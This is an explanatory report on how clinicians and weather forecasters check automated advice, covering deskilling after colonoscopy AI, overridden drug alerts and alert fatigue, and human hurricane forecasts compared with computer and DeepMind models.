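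When the software was wrong, trained clinicians got four of six decisions right, and trainees got none of four right. The apparent benefit of expertise is large, but it rests on only ten decisions. Even if training made no difference, the trained clinicians would make all four of the right decisions about 7% of the time.

When the software was right, the trainees made 11 right decisions out of 16, compared with 9 out of 16 for the trained clinicians. The trained clinicians' accuracy depended little on whether the software was right, as one would expect if they mostly ignored it. Ignoring it would protect them from bad advice but also deprive them of good advice. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment seem to have been more discerning, since they resisted more of the wrong ratings without rejecting more of the right ones.

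The researchers meant to remove every statement of the diagnosis from the children's records, but they left in one sentence saying that a child had autism. The software wrongly suggested that this child did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the record without it. Those who decided wrongly may have missed the sentence or chosen to disregard it. This one record accounts for six of the ten decisions made with wrong advice.

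### A second source in memory

Experts can check a machine's output against what they already know, even without consulting another document. In the earlier formula, expertise should mainly raise *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error. It may also raise *a*, the chance of acting on the discovery, because an expert has better reason to trust her own judgment over the machine's.

But an expert's memory only works as a second source if she consults it, and seeing the AI's answer first can change what she remembers. A radiologist who reads "benign" may start looking for reasons a shadow is harmless, and her judgement is then no longer independent of the AI's answer. The pilots who saw the computer's suggested route early had a similar problem.

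Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer probably helps, but it doesn't always prevent errors. Alberdi and colleagues' readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's marks, and they still seem to have missed more cancers. The dermatology doctors who used CORA had already committed to an answer, yet they abandoned 17 of 48 right answers after seeing CORA's wrong one. In the aneurysm study, the radiologists had to look at the AI's marks first, but the very experienced ones still dismissed the false marks. The expert's confidence may matter as much as the order. An experienced radiologist can recognise a looping vessel with confidence whatever the AI shows, but a faint shadow leaves her with doubts that the AI's answer can settle.

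### Whether the skill survives

If people practise less because a machine does the work, this second source may deteriorate. The simulator study of 16 airline pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues, reported by Inside Science, suggests that some skills fade more than others. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with reasoning, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or working out what was wrong with a failed instrument.

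This is worrying for cross-checking, because a pilot needs that reasoning to tell whether the automation has made a mistake. But Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the same pilots reasoned before they came to rely on automation, so some may never have been good at it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study from Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, in which 19 experienced endoscopists looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced a detection AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4% for colonoscopies they did without the AI.

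A similar loss of skill in people who check a machine's output would have a modest effect. If *d* fell by the same fifth in the first worked example, the catch rate would drop from 32% to about 25%, and the residual error would rise from 4.3% to 4.7%.

The endoscopists may not have lost any skill. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling for another reason. With 1,443 colonoscopies, a fall this large is unlikely to be chance, but a larger sample would not rule out these other explanations. Even if the AI was responsible, endoscopists used to its help may have searched less thoroughly when they worked without it, a habit that might be much easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

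*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in Norway, found no lasting change. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detection AI. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced endoscopists, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but the difference almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for which endoscopist did each colonoscopy.

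The Norwegian result does not cleanly refute the Polish one. The Polish study measured unaided work in a period when the endoscopists were also using AI, while the Norwegian trial measured it after they had stopped, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and its estimate for experienced endoscopists is imprecise enough to be compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%.

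The experienced endoscopists in Norway also had little reason to become dependent on the AI, because it didn't help them. They found polyps in 26.7% of patients while using it, slightly fewer than before. The inexperienced endoscopists did benefit, and their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. But by the last phase they had gained well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

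People who learn a job with AI from the start might never develop the skill. The little evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists whose early training included AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But they compared only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

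## What overridden clinical alerts show

Hospital prescribing records show that doctors dismiss most of the safety warnings that appear when they order drugs, in some hospitals more than nine in ten. In most of the experiments described so far, by contrast, people followed a machine's mistakes too readily. But the high dismissal rate isn't good evidence that doctors check the warnings, because a doctor who compares every warning with the patient's chart can leave the same record as one who dismisses them unread.

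### How an alert becomes an override

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies, age, kidney function and other medicines. If the order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert. An active alert is a pop-up that blocks the order until the doctor clicks a button or gives a reason. A passive alert is a line of text that the doctor can ignore. Overriding either kind means going ahead with the original order.

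*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examines passive alerts in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul, where about 374,000 drug orders triggered about 39,000 alerts in less than a year. The alert rules took little account of the individual patient's condition, so an alert could be correct about the drug but irrelevant to the patient.

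Mistakes in patients' records also cause useless alerts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care units at an American teaching hospital, describes a record that listed a seafood reaction as an iodine allergy. The software therefore warned against amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine.

The log typically records the alert, whether the order went ahead, and sometimes a reason. In those intensive care units, prescribers could override without explanation or choose from a short list that included "Will monitor" and "Patient tolerated before". They overrode 26,501 alerts in five months and gave "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for only 268. Reviewers examined 93 of the 268 and agreed with the override in 61 cases. They disagreed with all 15 overrides of drug-interaction alerts, but they counted an override as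 inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk, however rarely it caused harm. Some prescribers may have meant by "Inaccurate warning" that the risk was too small to matter.

Alert logs don't show whether the doctor looked anything up before responding to an alert, so they can't be used to distinguish cross-checking from habit. They also contain only the alerts that appeared. If the software fails to warn about a dangerous drug and the doctor prescribes it, that omission error isn't counted in the override rate.

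Logs can also miscount overrides. Park and colleagues reviewed patients' records for 382 alerts, 200 logged as overridden and 182 as accepted. Doctors had often withdrawn an order after an alert, then placed the identical order again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total from 200 to 355, so about 85% of the apparent acceptances were overrides.

### A thousand alerts

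Suppose the software shows 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are valid, meaning that the doctor should change the order. Doctors override 750 of the 900 invalid alerts and 50 of the 100 valid ones. The override rate is 80%, and about 94% of the overrides (750 of 800) are appropriate. The doctors override half of the valid alerts, even though these two percentages make them look independent-minded and nearly always right.

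The 94% is also only four percentage points better than chance, because 90% of the alerts were invalid and doctors who dismissed alerts at random would score 90%.

| Doctors' behaviour | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides | Valid warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 80% | 94% | 50 of 100 |
| Dismissing 80% at random | 80% | 90% | 20 of 100 |
| Dismissing everything unread | 100% | 90% | 0 of 100 |

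To see whether doctors can tell valid alerts from invalid ones, researchers have to compare how often doctors override each kind. In the example, doctors override 83% of invalid alerts and 50% of valid ones, so they can tell them apart, but not very well. To calculate these rates, reviewers have to judge whether both the accepted and the overridden alerts were valid, and in most studies they judge only the overridden ones.

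Doctors in the example accept 200 alerts, of which 150 are invalid. They also ignore 50 valid warnings, so they make 200 wrong decisions, twice as many as if they had dismissed every alert. Their choices are better than dismissing every alert only if missing a valid warning is more than three times as bad as making a needless change. That is plausible for a fatal allergy but less so for a minor interaction.

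### What the field studies found

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, a range that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues still cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). Newer estimates are no lower. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found that clinicians overrode an average of 90% of drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed put the average at just under 80% in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

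Neither average is much use for predicting what will happen in a particular hospital. In the 2024 analysis, nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

Estimates of how many overrides are appropriate vary even more. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from about 3% to over 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies and describes the usual method, in which pharmacists or doctors read the patient's chart and apply criteria they agreed on in advance. Reviewers within a study generally agree closely, partly because they share criteria, but another team might have chosen different ones.

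The table shows two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. Nanji and colleagues studied outpatients, and Wong and colleagues studied intensive care.

| Alert about | Outpatients: override rate | Outpatients: overrides appropriate | Intensive care: override rate | Intensive care: overrides appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
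| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 97% | 88% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 2% | 14% |

The override rates for kidney alerts are fairly similar, but the reviewers faulted most of the outpatient overrides and approved most of those in intensive care. The patients, software and criteria all differed. For example, a dose that is dangerous for an outpatient with failing kidneys can be right for an intensive-care patient on dialysis.

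Reviewers can reach opposite verdicts on similar data. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in American primary care over the same three years as Nanji's outpatient study, and clinicians again overrode 60% of them. But its reviewers considered 68% of the overrides they examined appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's study. They had sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, which seems unlikely to explain the higher figure. Poly and colleagues' lowest figure for appropriate overrides of interaction alerts is 0%, which appears to come from a tiny and unusual sample, the 15 overrides marked "Inaccurate warning".

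Results for allergy alerts are more consistent. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analysed more than 150,000 of these alerts in one American health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of them for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients, and reviewers approved more than 96% of the overrides. Often the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. In the "Inaccurate warning" study, this was the reviewers' reason for approving 30 of the 40 appropriate allergy overrides. The prescribers may not have had the same reason, though, since an override can be right even if the prescriber doesn't know why.

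### How many valid warnings clinicians heeded

When nobody has judged the accepted alerts, assuming they were all valid gives an upper limit on the share of valid warnings that clinicians heeded.

Zenziper Straichman, Kurnik and colleagues (2017) studied alerts at Israel's largest hospital in *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients*. They found that 37% of about 391,000 prescriptions triggered at least one alert, and that prescribers accepted 5.3% of the alerts. An expert panel considered 88.6% of the overrides in two departments justified. If those departments were typical, prescribers accepted 53 of every 1,000 alerts and overrode 947, about 108 of them without justification. Even if all the accepted alerts were valid, prescribers heeded at most 53 of 161 valid alerts, or about a third. By the same method, the outpatient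 clinicians in Nanji's study heeded at most 43% of valid interaction alerts and 78% of valid allergy alerts.

Park and colleagues judged both the alerts and the responses, so their data can be used to estimate how often doctors responded correctly. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were valid. Doctors heeded 13 of these (46%) and justifiably overrode 340 of the 354 invalid ones (96%). They were much more likely to override an invalid alert than a valid one, but they still ignored more than half of the valid alerts.

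The repeated orders suggest that some doctors reconsidered after an alert. The published counts imply that 14 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted were valid, and doctors kept the change after 13 of those. After the 168 invalid alerts, they went back to the original order 154 times.

These figures are rough. The researchers studied 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the reviewers agreed only modestly, especially about whether a response was appropriate. The sample also contained nearly equal numbers of logged overrides and acceptances. If 62% of alerts were logged overrides, as in an earlier study at the hospital, doctors would have heeded about 37% of valid warnings.

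### Harm after overrides

Few studies have followed patients to see whether ignoring a valid alert harmed them. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues found five studies that looked for harm from drugs, and all five reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

It is unclear how much of this harm the doctors would have prevented by obeying the alerts. Reviewers often call an override inappropriate because the patient was at high risk, and high-risk patients come to harm more often anyway. But the possible consequences are serious. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 28.5% of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of low or sharply falling blood pressure, and 21.5% put them at risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

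Alerts can still help when doctors override most of them. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an American review of patient-safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering with decision support reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm. Some of the benefit may come from the electronic ordering itself.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that clinicians stop giving enough attention to alerts, including valid ones, because they see too many or too many are irrelevant. It is a common explanation for high override rates, but researchers rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined how to measure fatigue and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

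A high override rate is a poor measure of inattention. If 93% of alerts are invalid, a perfectly attentive doctor will override 93% of them. Ray and colleagues suggest looking instead for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. They also suggest comparing alert types. A tired clinician would probably dismiss all types at similar rates, whereas one who overrides mainly interaction alerts may have misjudged that particular risk.

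Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is overload, in which clinicians with too much work, complicated patients and many uninformative alerts cannot pick out the useful ones. The second is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to seeing it. Over three and a half years, the 112 primary care clinicians in the study, who worked in and around New York City, received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

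Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. At that rate, a clinician with 35% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with 16.5%, which is roughly the gap between the top and bottom quarters of the group.

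Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined only for the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine. But they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so some alerts may lose their effect over time.

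Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those who had accepted it. This difference may not come from fatigue, since a doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. The study covered more than a million alerts, too many for the researchers to review by hand, so its data don't distinguish doctors who remember their earlier decision from those who no longer read the warning.

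Annual workload may also be the wrong measure. In the Israeli hospital, prescribers accepted alerts about half as often on night shifts, but more often at weekends. Timing within the day's work matters too. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being prompted to update something else that was not a priority at that moment.

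### Why clinicians ignore alerts that students obey

In Lyell's prescribing experiment, medical students withheld a safe drug two-thirds of the time when shown a false alert against it. Practising doctors routinely dismiss false alerts. Seniority may explain some of the difference, but the situations also differed in other ways.

The two studies differ most obviously in how often the alerts were right. In Seoul, about 7% were valid, so a doctor who knew nothing else about an alert would do best to override it unless missing a valid warning was at least about 13 times as bad as making a needless change. In Lyell's experiment, the alerts were right in half of the scenarios that had them, so following one made sense if the two mistakes were equally bad. The same person could reasonably ignore the Seoul alerts and follow the experimental ones without reading either. This reasoning doesn't excuse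 the students who looked up the safe drug and still withheld it.

Familiarity with the patient also seems to matter a lot. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, judging from the published counts, only 4% when the patient hadn't. Past use gives clinicians a second source to check the alert against, but a weak one if the danger comes from a higher dose or from taking the drug for years. The students in the experiment had no such familiarity, only a short description of a fictional patient.

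The two groups were also at different points in the decision. A prescribing alert usually interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, and overriding the alert lets her finish the prescription. The radiologists and pilots who followed bad advice often saw it while they were still making up their minds.

Clinicians may also resist advice more when following it means extra work. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Primary care clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, mostly saying that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They put off another 14.6% until the next visit, and some commented that the decision belonged to another doctor. In Lyell's experiment, by contrast, students could follow an alert by leaving a drug out, while checking the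 alert took time. A fair test of this explanation would use equally reliable alerts and vary only the work needed to follow them.

Clinicians who override most alerts may still depend on the software when it shows no alert. A doctor might dismiss 90 of 100 warnings but assume that any order without a warning is safe. She would look sceptical in the log, even if she was making the same omission errors as the students. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* lists both overdependence on alerts and alert fatigue among the unintended consequences of decision support.

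### Filtered alerts and predictive warnings

Machine learning could reduce the number of useless alerts by learning which ones to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that systems learning from prescribers' responses have proved feasible in single-site studies. One danger is that such a system will learn to hide whatever doctors ignore. In the thousand-alert example, 50 of the 800 overrides were mistakes, and a filter trained on overrides would treat those 50 as correct.

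A safer approach is to look for evidence about the patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) identifies false allergy alerts using statements that the patient has tolerated the drug.

Any filter will probably remove some valid alerts too. Suppose one removes 700 of the 900 invalid alerts and 10 of the 100 valid ones. The valid share then rises from 10% to 31%, but if doctors still heed only half of the valid alerts, they will act on 45 instead of 50. They will act on more valid alerts than before only if they heed more than about 56% of the 90 that remain.

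A lower override rate after alerts are removed wouldn't prove that clinicians had changed how they treat the remaining ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant interaction alerts. If the hospital had removed half of its alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding all of those, the rate would have fallen by the same amount even if they treated the rest as before.

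Alerts written by AI may also be right more often. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the expert panel faulted few of the red alerts, and clinical officers completely ignored less than a quarter of them, far below the override rates for most drug alerts. This fits the idea that clinicians follow alerts more when the alerts are right more often. However, the panel assessed whether the advice was unsafe or inappropriate, and advice can pass that test more easily than a test of whether the doctor should change the order.

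Warnings that predict an illness are harder to check than warnings about a drug. Software may warn, before the signs are clear, that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a nurse finds nothing wrong, the warning could still be right, because the patient could develop sepsis in the next few hours. If staff treat the patient early and he stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm.

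Four of Ray and colleagues' 22 reviews cover sepsis alerts or monitoring. By their tally, three report accuracy and the fourth reports how often staff accepted the alerts, but none reports both. These reviews therefore can't show whether staff heed valid warnings more often than false ones.

Research on wearable monitors gives some idea of what happens when warnings of deterioration are often false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient. In some cases they disabled the alarms, which would reduce overrides but also remove any valid warnings.

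## What weather forecasters add to computer guidance

Weather forecasters should be among the experts best placed to learn when to correct a machine. When they depart from a computer's prediction, they usually find out within days whether they were right, whereas a doctor who dismisses an alert may never learn whether it was correct. Forecasters can also compare many computer models and learn from decades of forecast scores. The National Hurricane Center, the US agency that forecasts hurricanes, publishes its own errors back to 1970.

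Forecasters call the output of computer models "guidance". Most of it comes from physics-based models, which calculate how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Newer AI models learn patterns from past weather. A forecast is usually off by some amount rather than right or wrong, so a catch rate is hard to define. Researchers instead compare the average error of the guidance with that of the forecasts people issue.

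### From guidance to an issued forecast

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters worked in 2012 at the US office that issues national rain and temperature forecasts. For rain in the next six to 12 hours, they relied heavily on observations, such as measurements of the air's moisture and instability. They relied more on models for later periods, and beyond 36 hours they almost always used their own blend of several models. They drew lines on a map to show how much rain would fall where, and software turned the lines into a grid.

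For temperatures three to seven days ahead, the forecaster chose how much weight to give each model, and software calculated the weighted average. The forecaster could then change the result at any of 448 places.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that hurricane forecasters issue a forecast every six hours, three hours after the observations it starts from. The main US global model, the GFS, takes about four hours to produce its results, so the newest run arrives too late. Forecasters instead use the previous run, after software shifts its predicted track to start from the storm's current position.

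### Better than one model, level with a blend

Novak and colleagues scored forecasts of at least an inch (25 mm) of rain in a day, using the threat score:

threat score = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a place where the forecast predicted at least an inch of rain and that much fell. The threat score ignores places where the forecast correctly predicted less, because otherwise a forecaster could score well by never predicting heavy rain. Suppose a model predicts at least an inch at 100 places, and that much falls at 100 places, but only 40 places are in both groups. The threat score is those 40 hits divided by the 160 places in either group, or 0.25, which was the GFS's score in 2012 for the first day ahead.

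Over two decades, the forecasters scored 20–40% higher than the GFS and another US model on first-day forecasts. From 2008 to 2012, they scored 5–15% higher than the stronger European model. In the example, a 30% higher score would mean getting about 49 places right instead of 40.

The forecasters had some advantage because the models' predictions were three to seven hours old when the forecasters issued theirs. The models also predicted an inch of rain less often than it fell, which lowered the models' scores. But after a statistical adjustment removed that bias, the forecasters still did significantly better than the GFS and the European model in 2011 and 2012.

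The forecasters did no better than software that blended US, European, British and Canadian models, corrected the rainfall amounts for typical errors, and adjusted them for mountains. In 2012, the blend's scores for an inch of rain were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasters', both one day and three days ahead. For the first day, the blend was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline, so it had no advantage from newer data.

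The temperature results were similar. Forecasters' errors were 4–5% smaller than those of a statistically corrected version of the GFS, even though they issued their forecasts four hours before it was available. The European centre also runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions. But in 2012, the average of those runs, corrected for recent errors, was significantly more accurate than the forecasters for forecasts five to seven days ahead.

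Comparing models improves a forecast partly because their errors can cancel out when averaged. If one model predicts 28°C, another predicts 33°C and the temperature reaches 30°C, the average of 30.5°C is closer than either prediction. Software can calculate that average too, so when forecasters outperform a single model, part of their gain may come from having several sources rather than from judging well between them.

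Between 1993 and 2012, the forecasters' yearly scores rose and fell closely with those of the two US models (correlations of 0.88 and 0.91). Some of this correlation would exist even if the forecasters ignored the models, because a year of difficult weather lowers everyone's score. But the forecasters also kept about the same lead while the models improved. An earlier analysis estimated that the GFS would need 14 years to match the forecasters' 2001 score, and Novak and colleagues estimated about 13 years to match their 2012 score. The forecasters probably kept their lead largely because the models they used were improving.

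### When more information makes judgement less consistent

Software will always produce the same blend from the same model output, but a forecaster might weigh the models differently on Tuesday than on Monday. Psychologists who study judgement have a way to separate this inconsistency from other causes of error. In its simplest form:

accuracy = predictability × matching × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the forecasts and the weather. Predictability is the correlation that the best possible weighting of the available information would achieve. Matching is how closely the forecaster's usual weighting resembles the best one, and consistency is how reliably forecasters apply their usual weighting.

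Stewart, Heideman and colleagues (1992), in *Effects of improved information on the components of skill in weather forecasting*, examined how better information affects the separate parts of a forecaster's skill. It should raise predictability, but it could lower consistency, because someone with more sources has more ways to weigh them. Suppose new data raise predictability from 0.80 to 0.88 while matching stays at 0.95. If consistency falls from 0.95 to 0.85, accuracy drops slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71. If consistency falls only to 0.90, accuracy rises to 0.75. A forecaster could therefore benefit less from an extra source than a simple formula would.

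### Unusual weather and what the scores leave out

Forecasters may still be valuable when the weather is unusual. Novak and colleagues point out that automatic corrections work best on recurring errors, and that software has few past cases of rare snowstorms or killing freezes to learn from. A forecaster may also recognise that a tropical cyclone in one model's output is spurious and remove that model from the blend.

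Average scores can hide how much forecasters improve on computer guidance. Suppose 1,000 temperature forecasts have an average error of 3 degrees, and ten of them, in unusual weather, are 12 degrees off. A forecaster who halved the error in those ten cases would reduce the overall average only from 3 degrees to 2.94, even though those ten forecasts could easily matter more to the public than the other 990.

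The evidence that forecasters do this is mixed. Their small changes to the corrected GFS temperatures reduced the average error by about 5%. Their rare changes of at least 8°F (4.4°C) were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%.

That is decent evidence that forecasters can tell when a particular source is badly wrong. But 15% is a small gain from such a large change. If the guidance was 4.3°F too cool and the forecaster added 8°F, the new forecast would be 3.7°F too warm, an improvement of about 14%. So either many of the large changes went too far, or some very good ones offset some bad ones. Forecasters could also see other models, and were probably most likely to make a large change when those models disagreed with the GFS. A blend of the models might have made many of the same corrections.

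Forecasts of extreme rain give less support to the idea. For three inches or more in a day, forecasters again did no better than the blend one day ahead, and three days ahead they were not significantly better than the leading single models either. But three inches of rain is only a rough stand-in for the rare disasters that this argument is about.

Hurricanes that strengthen suddenly are a better test. Rapid intensification is an increase in a storm's maximum winds of at least 30 knots (about 35 mph) in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues compared official forecasts with models for storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025. The official forecasts detected more of the episodes and had higher threat scores than the models in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. The comparison may overstate the skill of forecasters who predict rapid intensification readily, because it leaves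 out false alarms about storms that never intensified rapidly. Most of the seasons it covers also came before the Hurricane Center had AI models.

Forecasters also make the parts of a forecast fit together. If one model predicts that a cold front will pass at noon and another predicts 6 pm, averaging them gives a slow cooling and a gradual wind change that neither model predicts. A forecaster can choose a time for the front and make the temperature, wind and rain agree with it. The average may still score better, because it is never as far off as a front predicted for the wrong time, but a builder deciding when to bring down a crane would probably prefer the forecaster's version.

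These scores also don't measure how well forecasters advise a mayor about an evacuation, or whether a forecast's wording is right. Wording may become a bigger concern as weather offices adopt language models. NOAA (2026), the weather service's parent agency, scheduled a talk whose title began "'Looks Good to Me' Doesn't Clear the Bar" for an August workshop, on automatically evaluating the models' output.

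### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind's model

The Hurricane Center began using AI models in its forecasts in 2025, after testing them with partners, according to WFSU News' *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). The table compares that year's official forecasts with those of an AI model from Google DeepMind, using the average distance in nautical miles between a storm's predicted and actual position. The corrected blend combines several models according to their past performance. The figures in each row cover the same set of forecasts, and the table includes only guidance that forecasters could have had in time to use.

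| Region and time ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | Corrected blend | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 128.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 159.1 |

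In three-day forecasts for the Atlantic, the forecasters' average error was 37% smaller than the GFS's but only 7% smaller than the blend's. DeepMind's average error was 18% smaller than the forecasters'.

Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic slight, which makes sense on the scale they use. They measure skill as the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple method based on the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. Three days ahead, the forecasters scored 72% and DeepMind scored 77%.

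The forecasters' small advantage over the blend may have come from DeepMind's model too. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts were about as skilful as the best blends. In 2025, forecasters could look at DeepMind's predictions, but the center added them to some of its blends only in 2026, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Forecasters may therefore have done better because they could use a good new source immediately. This is useful, but the advantage lasts only until the blends include that source too.

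The forecasters would have predicted most tracks better by copying DeepMind, just as the dermatology doctors would have done better by copying CORA. But this was the DeepMind model's first season, so the forecasters had little reason to expect it to do so well. The three-day Atlantic comparison includes 103 forecasts, but the sample is effectively smaller because they cover at most 11 storms and consecutive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

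Copying DeepMind's forecasts would not have helped the human forecasters predict how strong storms would become. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, both had an average error of 14.6 knots. In the eastern Pacific, the human forecasters were more accurate at every range, with an average three-day error of 10.5 knots compared with DeepMind's 12.9.

Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, told AFP, in a report published by eNCA, that specialists can use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, while an algorithm does not use those data. Official track forecasts have been more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect, which Cangialosi and colleagues attribute to extra observations, such as those from aircraft. But these observations also improve the models, so the difference doesn't show how much the forecasters added.

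### A steadier forecast

By 2026, forecasters knew how well DeepMind's model had done, but its track forecasts were still more accurate than theirs. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. In these figures, which run to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days ahead. DeepMind was about level with the forecasters on storm strength, and the corrected blend did best. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind was still ahead on track in mid-October.

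These results come mostly from the Pacific. Commander (2026) reports in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* that the Atlantic had only ten named storms in 2026, one of which became a hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes.

Researchers at the University at Albany ran a larger test, covering 385 storms around the world between June 2022 and May 2026, and found a smaller advantage over people. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), reports that the model outperformed the US government's hurricane models and was about as accurate as professional forecasters for predictions more than a day ahead. It was at least as reliable as existing tools at predicting rapid intensification, with fewer false alarms. But it tended to underestimate storms' peak strength, and its accuracy varied between oceans. A forecaster who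 knows about these weaknesses could correct for them, but so could software if the errors are regular enough.

Part of DeepMind's lead may arise because forecasters deliberately tend to move the official track gradually. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth with each new run, and people cannot plan an evacuation around a forecast that does the same. Suppose a new run moves a predicted landfall 100 miles east and the forecaster moves the official one only 50. The official forecast is then 50 miles too far west if the change is real, but the public has seen only half of the swing if the next run moves back.

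For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions varied widely before settling on a shift to the east. Franklin thought the official forecast had found the right track faster and had been steadier about the timing.

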